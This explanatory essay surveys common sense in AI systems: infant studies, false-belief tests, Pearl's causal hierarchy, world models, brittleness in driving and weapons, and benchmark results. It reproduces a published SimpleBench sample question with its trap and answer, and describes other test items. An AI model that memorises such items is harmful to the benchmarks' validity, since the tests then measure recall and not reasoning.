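# Common-Sense Physical and Social Understanding in AI Systems, and What Its Gaps Mean for High-Stakes Autonomous Use

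## What common-sense understanding is and how it is tested

Common-sense understanding is the grasp of objects and people that lets an ordinary adult predict what will happen next without special training. A driver can tell at a glance whether a car will fit between two parked ones. Someone who sees a man run after a bus and then stop can usually say why. Perhaps the bus has pulled too far ahead, or he has noticed that it is the wrong one. Both examples come from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), a test of 522 questions about photographs and video clips. People scored 93.1% on the test, and the best of 25 AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

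Researchers have wanted machines with common sense since the 1950s. This has become more urgent now that AI systems drive cars, control robots and help armed forces choose targets. A system that acts on its own may face a situation its developers never tested, and some mistakes kill people or cannot be undone.

### Objects

Psychologists call the physical half of common sense intuitive physics. It consists of expectations people have about objects without formal study, such as that objects persist when hidden, stay solid and fall when unsupported. These expectations are good but imperfect. *Intuitive Physics* (Ullman, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a well-known error. When shown a drawing of a ball rolling out of a spiral tube, many people, including physics students, think the ball will keep curving, but it rolls straight. Such errors largely disappear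 when people watch a realistic moving scene instead of a sketch, so the human standard depends partly on how the question is presented.

Researchers disagree about how people predict what objects will do. One account is that people run a rough mental simulation, much as a computer game calculates where a falling crate will land. Another is that they use simple rules of thumb, such as "if it's tall, it'll fall". The two methods give the same answer for most towers of blocks and different answers only for unusual ones, such as a tall tower with a very broad base. A correct answer is therefore little evidence of which method someone used, and the same problem arises when testing machines.

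Babies cannot answer questions, so experimenters time how long they look. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed babies a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached it. In the impossible event, the screen made its full swing, passing through the space where the box stood. The babies looked longer at the impossible event. A preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the possible one, because they had already lost interest in the full swing.

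This is a violation-of-expectation test, which compares the surprise shown at a possible event with the surprise shown at a matched impossible one. Researchers have disputed for decades how to interpret the results. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which event 36 babies saw first and concluded that novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times. A baby who has not quite tired of the full swing may keep watching because it is familiar, without thinking about the box. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* measured pupil size, another sign of surprise, in 9- to 10-month-olds and found no clear effect.

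Many experiments besides the drawbridge study support the case for early knowledge. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) draws on experiments in which young infants kept track of hidden objects and expected things to be solid and to move along continuous paths. Newly hatched chicks showed these abilities too. Spelke argues that children start life with at least six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Other researchers think experience supplies more of this knowledge than she allows. The disagreement matters for AI because, if evolution supplied this core knowledge, a machine that starts without it has more to learn from its data than a baby does.

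### Other people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe, want and intend, and to use that knowledge. The standard test is a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. The person taking the test has to say where Maxi will look first when he comes back.

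The correct answer is the cupboard. To give it, a child must remember both places, notice that Maxi missed the move, conclude that he still believes the chocolate is in the cupboard, and predict his action from that belief rather than from where the chocolate is. The test needs a false belief because, if the mother had left the chocolate alone, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by naming where the chocolate is.

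Younger children consistently say "the drawer", so they are not guessing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Some evidence suggests an earlier start. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a study in which 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched for a toy in its new place, even though she had not seen anyone move it. Most researchers still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years.

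A good tester also changes the story so that, for example, Maxi watches the move through the window and the right answer becomes the drawer. A child or machine that has only learned to pick the first hiding place will pass the original test but fail this one.

Correctly answering every question about someone's beliefs shows only part of the ability, called literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind means taking those beliefs into account to act well. A household robot that can say where Maxi will look, but lets him search an empty cupboard, has only literal theory of mind.

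### Machines that learn by predicting

Most current AI systems are deep networks, which are stacks of simple calculations whose results depend on many adjustable values, often billions. A program sets these values automatically. The network makes a prediction, and the program compares it with what actually came next, then uses a standard procedure to adjust each value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

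A language model learns from text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from those before it. After "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", the next word is often "broke" or "shattered". The main dispute is whether a network that gets better at predicting such words has learned about glass or only about sentences that contain the word "glass".

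Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer, and often to write out some reasoning before it replies. A multimodal model also takes images or video, which it turns into tokens as it does text. An agent is a model that issues commands to a program or a machine, using the result of each to select the next, until it signals that the task is done. A person can ignore a language model's bad advice about driving on an icy road, but an agent driving the car carries out its own bad decisions.

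A network might also contain a world model or a causal model. A world model represents a situation and how it changes, and can be used to predict the results of actions. A causal model represents what causes what, including how changing one thing would affect others. A barometer shows how this differs from prediction alone. Its needle drops before a storm, so it predicts the weather well, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather.

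Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. For example, a self-driving car trained on dry roads in California may later have to drive in snow. It might cope if it had a sound causal model of how tyres grip the road, but a record of what usually happened on dry roads would help little.

### Giving machines the tests

A tester can type the false-belief story into a language model and read its answer. But the famous versions, and thousands of discussions of them, are widely available online, so the answer may have been in the model's training data. Changed stories therefore matter even more when testing models than when testing children.

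The looking-time test carries over in a neater way, since a network that learns by prediction comes with its own measure of surprise, namely the size of its error. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, lay out the procedure for video models. The tester prepares two clips that match except for one event. In one, say, a ball rolls behind a screen and is there when the screen lifts; in the other it has vanished. The model receives the opening frames and predicts what follows, usually as a compressed numerical description of the coming frames and not as a picture. A program measures the gap between that prediction and the real continuation, and averages it over the clip to give an error, E. The surprise score is then

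S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

and a positive S counts as a correct answer. A model that guesses gets half the pairs right. The reasoning, as Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, put it, is that if a model's predictions capture real physics, possible clips should surprise it less.

That reasoning is flawed because S can be positive for reasons unrelated to physics, since any sudden change may raise the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) therefore compares an object that abruptly changes colour with one that jumps to a random place. Only the jump breaks the continuity of motion.

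To see where in the picture the error arose, Xu and Cai computed S twice for each of 150 pairs of clips, once over the whole frame and once over only the patches where the impossible event happened. For one pair the score was 0.0691 in those patches and −0.0169 over the whole frame, so averaging turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The two methods disagreed on 28.7% of pairs, and 19 pairs came out right only over the whole frame, which means the extra "surprise" lay somewhere other than the violation. The 28.7% figure warrants caution because it comes from early in the training of a small model that got fewer than half the pairs right by either method, and agreement had risen to about 89% by the end of training. Even so, a positive S is evidence of an expectation about objects only if the error occurs where and when the violation does.

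### From logic to DARPA

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made the first well-known proposal for a program with common sense in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He wanted a program that would accept facts as well as orders and deduce what followed from them. McCarthy and Minsky called it the "advice taker". In McCarthy's example, the program has to work out how he can get to the airport. Given that he is at his desk and his car is at home, and given some rules about walking and driving, it should conclude that he must walk to the car and drive.

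The obvious problem with writing down common sense is the number of facts. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write them down by hand in logical form, and the work went on for decades. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* calls this kind of task "essentially never-ending". The logical form was also a problem, because everyday concepts lack the sharp boundaries of logical symbols. A question phrased slightly differently from the stored fact could therefore find no match.

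In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a way to test for common-sense knowledge without writing it all down. He named the test after Terry Winograd, who had published an example decades earlier. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which object is meant, so a reader has to know something about containers. By about 2020, language models were getting roughly nine in ten right, and many researchers decided that the test had been weaker than it looked.

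DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a Machine Common Sense programme in October 2018, with research due to start in June 2019 and run for about four years. Knapp's *How do you teach common sense?* reports that DARPA requested a modest $6.2 million for the programme in its 2019 budget. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants to Build Computers With 'Common Sense'* (2018) put the agency's wider AI campaign at about $2 billion over five years.

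In its 2018 call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)*, the military agency DARPA offered to fund work on a machine that knows what a toddler knows. It explained that developers had to train or program each system for every situation, while armed forces meet situations nobody prepared for. DARPA wanted systems that could make sense of what their sensors picked up, work with people who leave the obvious unsaid, and adapt to new tasks without masses of new data. It also wanted to use common sense to check the reasonableness of any AI system's actions, "especially in novel situations", which is the use most relevant to autonomous action.

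The programme had two halves. In the first, teams were to build models that learned like a child and, by the end, matched an 18-month-old's grasp of objects, places and agents. The tests included violation of expectation. In the second, teams were to build a store of general knowledge by reading the web "like a research librarian". CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, reported later results from the first half, including robots that learned in simulation to grasp objects and adapt to obstacles. Language models trained on web text ended up doing much of the work planned for the second half.

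### Three views

People who study the remaining gaps fall roughly into three camps. One holds that deep learning picks up regularities in its data without learning the causal and world models that common sense requires, so it will keep failing in unfamiliar situations. Another holds that networks are acquiring such models, because beyond a certain point nothing else predicts as well, and that the gaps will shrink with better data and training. The third holds that whether a system understands is the wrong question, and that it should be allowed to act alone when tests in realistic conditions show that it fails rarely enough.

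The first two camps disagree partly about how well models do on physical and social tests designed to rule out shortcuts, and about what researchers find when they look inside a trained network. They also disagree about what would count as evidence of understanding. Sceptics can always dismiss a passed test as too easy, as happened with the Winograd schemas, while optimists can always attribute a failure to the model being out of date.

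The argument over tested reliability depends on distribution shift, the difference between the conditions a system was tested in and those it meets in use. Driverless cars cover many miles on roads that engineers can study, so engineers can use crash records to find out whether accidents come from missing common sense or from more ordinary faults. War provides no such record, and an enemy may try to make the situation unlike anything in the tests. This problem applies both to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and to decision-support systems, which propose or rank options, such as targets, for a person to approve.

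## The case that deep learning lacks causal and world models

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". Pearl, who won the Turing Award largely for showing how machines can reason with probabilities, admitted that nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he argued that it finds only correlations, while an intelligent machine also has to know what would happen if it changed something. He called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

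### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level is seeing, which includes asking how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second is doing, which includes asking whether taking an aspirin will make a headache go away. The highest is imagining, which includes asking whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Imagining is harder than doing because the person asking already knows the outcome and has to make the imagined case consistent with it.

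Two expressions separate seeing from doing. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to hold. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone steps in and makes X hold. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with two dice, where X is their sum and Y their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference has to be 0:

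P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1

Now suppose the scorekeeper writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show. Writing a number does nothing to the dice, which match one time in six:

P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6

In Pearl's mathematics, every variable gets its value from a mechanism, a rule that computes it from other variables and from chance. To work out the result of an action that sets a variable to a chosen value, one replaces that variable's mechanism with the value, leaves the other mechanisms alone and recomputes everything. Anyone who knew all the mechanisms could answer questions on all three levels, but people usually have only the data that the mechanisms produced.

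Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any set of mechanisms, even complete data from one level do not settle every question on the level above. "Almost any" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. More data of the same kind or a faster computer would not help, because some other set of mechanisms fits the same data but gives different answers to those questions.

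The theorem applies even to good experiments. In a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug may recover, and so may half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

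Researchers can get around the theorem by adding assumptions. Someone who already knows which variables influence which can often calculate the effect of an action from existing records, without running an experiment, and Pearl spent decades working out when this is possible. So the theorem only rules out getting causal knowledge from observation alone. It leaves open whether a network could get the missing assumptions from another source.

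### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one program produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

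Some invented numbers show what would happen if a system acted on that rule. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients.

| Patients | Care they received | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | Intensive care | 5 | 25 |
| 900 without asthma | Home | 90 | 90 |

A model trained on these records learns that

P(death | asthma) = 5/100 = 0.05

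P(death | no asthma) = 90/900 = 0.10

Both figures are correct. The model ranks people with asthma as the safer group, so a system that acts on the ranking sends them home. But the 5% is their death rate in intensive care, and the decision depends on a different quantity:

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 25/100 = 0.25

Of the next 100 patients with asthma, 25 die instead of 5. The system has killed 20 people by acting on an accurate statistic.

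The records do not contain the last column of the table, because nobody with asthma stayed at home. The records could be identical if asthma really protected people and intensive care made no difference to them, and then sending these patients home would be harmless. A larger network would only estimate the 5% more precisely. Testing on other patients from the same hospital would confirm that figure, since those with asthma would also have gone to intensive care.

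The problem can also arise when every group is represented in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues constructed a case in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, but giving the drug to everyone would have lowered survival from 40% to 25%. The drug looked effective because doctors had been prescribing it for a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease.

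In the pneumonia project, neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The team still refused to use the networks on patients because, although it knew several ways to fix the asthma error, nobody could read the networks to find similar errors. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and therefore been rated low-risk. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, the asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that extra care was again the reason.

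### What text and trial and error add

One reply is that medical textbooks describe the danger of asthma to pneumonia patients, and language models are trained on those textbooks. Text contains many reports of what happened when people acted, and arguments about what would have happened if they had acted differently. It is therefore not purely observational data, so the theorem does not stop a network from learning about causes from it.

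Pearl accepted this in September 2023, when Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI was still on the ladder's lowest level. He answered that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" for programs trained on text. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle about a firing squad, in which a captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. He would not have, because the second rifleman's shot was enough to kill him. After some prompting, ChatGPT gave an explanation that Pearl graded A+.

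Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. This was a guess about one program in 2023. The theorem doesn't support that guess, because the theorem concerns what data can establish, not what a network builds from the data. Researchers have since looked for causal models inside trained networks, including some that predict orbits.

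Pearl explained his position more fully to Peterman in *Turing Award Winner*. He said a language model does not break the rules of the ladder, because doctors and scientists have already climbed it and the model summarises what they wrote. He proposed testing a system without this help, by giving it raw patient records and some experiments to run, but no articles from the internet, and seeing what it can work out. He did not believe a language model could pass. A human scientist who had never read anything would also do badly on this test, but Pearl's answer is that babies manage a simple version of it in the crib, where they play with their toys until they know which ones make a noise. In January 2026, in a conversation with Harris titled *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he was still arguing that language models would not lead to general intelligence.

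Trial and error is the other source of causal data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn a reward, so it gets data on the results of its own interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues list it under "doing". Pearl, in the 2023 interview, put it at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program learns that one move wins more often than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it has never tried, or about the effect of doing two things together. This is too strong, because chess networks often rate positions well even when those positions were not in their training. But there is no guarantee that the ratings hold for positions far from those they trained on.

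Developers now train language-model agents by trial and error as well. An agent can change a program, run it and learn from whether the tests pass, thousands of times, and its mistakes do almost no harm. But nobody can let a system learn by trial and error which patients die at home. Watching other people act is a poor substitute. Video of traffic shows drivers braking but may miss their reasons, just as the hospital's records leave out why some patients went to intensive care.

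Pearl's 2018 claim that deep learning is stuck at association therefore fails for models trained on text and for agents that act. The theorem still applies to a system that learns from passive records and then makes decisions those records cannot settle. A language model might well catch the asthma rule, because people have written about asthma, but it would have much less information about a pattern nobody had noticed.

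### Predicting the consequences of actions

Other sceptics begin with how little experience people need. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, published in 2017 by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, argued that children bring an early grasp of physics and psychology to everything they learn. One example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which a player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A network trained by reinforcement learning had about 924 hours of play, while the person it was compared with had about two. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would need retraining. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Ford in a 2018 interview for *Architects of Intelligence* that AI designers should study how newborns gradually come to understand the world, though nobody knew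 how much of that was innate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, uses this comparison to argue against language models. In *World Models*, a lecture given on 1 April, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can. He thinks differences in data explain much of this. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry some two million bytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The arithmetic is right, but it measures the amount of data rather than what a learner can get from it, so an hour spent looking at a bedroom wall counts as much as an hour in a playground.

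His main argument, which does not depend on that comparison, is that an agent must predict the consequences of its actions before choosing one if it is to act well. In his account, agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect". That overstates the difference, because a language model can write out a prediction of what will happen before it issues a command. It is less clear whether predictions in words are good enough for physical tasks, such as judging how far a full cup can tilt without spilling.

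LeCun's alternative goes back to a position paper, LeCun (2022), and his slides from the following year, LeCun (2023), list its parts. A perception module turns what the cameras see into a description of the situation, s₀. An actor module proposes a series of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on. A world model predicts the situation after each one:

s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on

A cost module then scores the predicted future. The score adds the distance between the final situation and the goal to a penalty for breaking a safety rule at any step, such as bringing a robot arm too close to a person. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. For long tasks, LeCun wants to stack several of these models. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high-level model plans a taxi and a flight, and a lower-level one works out how to reach the street.

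LeCun's design for the world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the present and future scenes into abstract descriptions and predicts the future description from the present one. Predicting the images themselves is harder because they contain unpredictable detail. Film of a street may show thousands of leaves moving in the wind, and no one can predict where each will be in two seconds. A network that has to predict every pixel averages over the possibilities and produces a blur, whereas JEPA's descriptions can omit the leaves and keep a cyclist. However, the network could also give every scene the same description, which would make every prediction correct but useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and training has to prevent it, for instance by favouring descriptions that carry a lot of information.

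A JEPA is a deep network, so LeCun's objection is to language models and networks that generate pictures, unlike that of critics who doubt deep learning altogether. In his slides, he credits V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, with "some level of common sense".

They also describe a world model that takes actions as an input as a causal model, but Pearl's distinction shows that it isn't necessarily one. If the recorded actions came from people who were responding to something outside the recording, the network can make the same mistake as the hospital. A robot that chose some of its actions at random would avoid this mistake. The safety penalties have a similar weakness, because they apply to predicted situations. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, a plan that spills coffee on someone can pass the safety check.

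### The money behind world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put its funding at $1.03 billion. It also described new papers from LeCun's circle which found that current models were still brittle. In July, LeCun was calling large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

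ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a growing number of other researchers who are also moving to world models, including Louis Castricato, who gave up his studies of language models at Brown University to start a company called Overworld. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, founded World Labs in San Francisco. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million funding round for Odyssey ML, another start-up in the field. These sums are small compared with the trillions that investors are committing to the leading language-model companies, and investors' expectations are in any case weak evidence about who is right.

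The companies also mean different things by "world model". Li wrote in June 2026 that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls and how objects respond to force. LeCun says in his slides that a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator. By Pearl's standard, statistical structure belongs to the level of seeing. A system could produce a convincing film of a glass falling off a table and still wrongly predict what would happen if a robot nudged the glass.

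### Brittleness

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, reached the sceptical view by studying safety-critical systems. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. For example, a vision system that finds lanes by their edges loses them when snow covers part of the markings, whereas a human driver fills in the rest from experience. Cummings distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to complete it. She argued that machine learning had only bottom-up reasoning and lacked "any sense of causality".

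She ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign is following a rule. Recognising a stop sign behind a branch takes knowledge, and a junction with contradictory signs takes expert judgment. Computers do well at tasks with little uncertainty if their sensors work. Most driving consists of such tasks, which is why demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads can be misleading.

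One of Cummings's cases is a minor crash involving a driverless shuttle. A lorry ahead of it backed up slowly to get more room, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as almost any human driver would. The shuttle could not reverse and had no rule for the situation, so it stayed still and the lorry hit it. Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples, which Cummings calls "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" because each new sensor or condition requires another round of data.

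Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that an algorithm needs tens of thousands of images to learn to recognise a tiger, whereas a modern multimodal model can often identify something from a description or a few examples. But her argument is about unfamiliar combinations, and recognising more objects does not answer it. The best model of 2026 was still far behind people on the everyday scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

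The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make the corresponding argument about language. Their book *Rebooting AI* (2019) called for systems with built-in knowledge of time, space and causality. For *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the start of a story in which a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Later models do not make that mistake, so critics who rely on single errors have to keep finding new ones. In 2025 Marcus was still arguing that language models lack dependable world models. His case is strongest when a model answers a question correctly and then fails a slightly altered version.

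Four years before her article on safety, Cummings applied her ranking to weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). She judged that a drone could plausibly hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, as many countries' missiles already did. She did not think that a drone hunting one man could, at the time, tell from live images that it had found him and that its weapon would kill only him. She thought machines were still several years from being able to make such decisions. To kill only the right man, a drone would need to recognise his face, detect who else is nearby and predict what they are about to do.

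Bengio objected to such weapons on other grounds. In a November 2018 interview that Slashdot excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried*, he distinguished defensive weapons that destroy drones from offensive ones that target people. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) reports his concern about "killer drones" and about surveillance by authoritarian governments. He was worried about who would use the drones, so giving them perfect common sense would not have reassured him. His view of the technology has since changed. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that machines had learned to handle language much earlier than people expected. By April 2026, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), he had turned to making sure that AI systems "will behave according to our instructions".

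## The case that common sense is being learned from data

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who reported that GPT-3 had a character die from drinking grape juice, also co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), which conceded that language models had beaten the pronoun test Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Optimists see a recurring pattern in which critics name something networks cannot do, and a few years later, or lately a few months later, networks do it without anyone having written in rules about objects or people.

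### Why prediction might be enough

The optimists' argument starts from how training works. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, p, and training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log₂ p(the token that actually came next)

Suppose that in a story, Omar took a sandwich out of the fridge, left it on a low bench beside his dog and went to answer the phone. The story continues, "When he came back, the sandwich was", and the next word is "gone". A network that has learned only which words tend to appear near "fridge" might predict "cold" and give "gone" a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 3.3. A network that represents where the sandwich is and how dogs behave might give "gone" a probability of 0.8, for a penalty of 0.3. These probabilities are invented, but training pushes a network from the first state towards the second.

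Memorising old text would not help much, because nobody has written this exact story before. A network also has a limited number of adjustable values, and one representation of objects, places and motives that helps with millions of stories is a better use of them than a separate trick for each story. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. To predict that name, a network has to follow the plot. The same reasoning applies to video, where a network that keeps track of a ball behind a screen can better predict the frames in which the ball rolls out.

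*HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used test, describes human readers in similar terms. When people read about a woman chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, they connect the story to "a rich model of the world". They know the dog is dry and doesn't want a bath, so they expect it to get wet and run away again.

A world model would lower the penalty, but a large enough collection of shortcuts might lower it nearly as much, which leaves a gap in the argument. If networks learn the shortcuts first, they should do well on ordinary cases and badly on the rare ones where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and those errors should become rarer as training improves. Test scores roughly fit this pattern, but only experiments on the networks' internals can show what has replaced the shortcuts.

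### The scores since 2018

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports results on the original 285 Winograd examples, where guessing scores about 50%. The first system to do better than chance scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later RoBERTa, a language model with extra training for the task, scored 90.1%, about the same as people.

Models nearly matched people even sooner on SWAG, a 2018 test in which a program picks the most likely continuation of a short description. *HellaSwag* reports that people scored 88% and the best models under 60% when SWAG came out, and that Google's BERT soon passed 86%. The paper introduced a harder replacement, also called HellaSwag. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept the ones that models rated plausible but people found silly. People scored about 95%, while the best models of 2019 scored under 50% on questions with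 four options. In March 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4.

SimpleBench followed in 2024. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes it as 213 written questions, each with six options, about space, time, social cues and trick wording. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. Nine people who answered some of the questions averaged 83.7%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists model scores up to November 2025, and Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark records, reported the June 2026 score.

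| Model | Date | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The last row is less certain than the others. It comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page where the browser company Tabbit copied the leaderboard on 8 September and marked the figures as unverified. That copy also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. But the introduction on SimpleBench's own site lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and puts people ahead of every model tested.

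The fastest change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. The blog Lao Guo's Learning Space reported that no leading model scored above 0.37% when the test came out in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found similarly fast change in other fields, where tests meant to stay hard for years lasted only months.

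This progress does not seem to have required a new architecture. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-4 are all transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Much of the later improvement came from larger networks, more data and training that teaches a model to reason in writing before it answers. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so it is less certain that the transformer design is enough for models from 2026 than for those from 2023.

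### A question about ice cubes

In one of SimpleBench's published sample questions, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She puts in an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

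It looks like a sum. Four minutes at five cubes a minute makes 20 cubes, so the third minute's share is

20 − 4 − 5 = 11

and both 20 and 11 are among the options. The right answer is zero. A pan hot enough to make an egg crispy melts ice quickly, and the question asks about whole cubes. The arithmetic is there to distract.

Random guessing would get one question in six right, or 16.7%. In SimpleBench's November 2025 table, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8% and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 10.7%. The smaller model's below-chance score suggests that it was choosing the trap answers. Later models must have learned to avoid most of the traps. The optimists have a fair point that a program could hardly do this on 213 different questions without some knowledge of ice, pans and people.

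### Being right every time

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model answers the same question correctly every time. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) measured both the share of answers that were right and the share of questions a model got right on every attempt. The test has 100 short questions in 20 groups, each group built around a particular mistake. In one question, the user's internet connection is down and the choice is between googling the problem and phoning the provider. In another, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is between walking and sailing there.

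Of the eight models Tang tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it reasoned before answering. It gave the right answer in 80.3% of attempts, but only 74.0% of the questions were answered correctly on every attempt. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7% and 27.0% on the same measures. Tang writes that each model answered each question ten times, but the published totals are out of 300, which implies three attempts, a less strict test of consistency.

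The published figures for three attempts at each question also show that the best model, Opus 4.6, mostly repeated its mistakes. It got 74 questions right every time, which accounts for 222 of its 241 correct answers. On the other 26 questions it was right in 19 of 78 attempts, or about a quarter, so asking it again would seldom have helped. Three questions were answered incorrectly by every model on every attempt.

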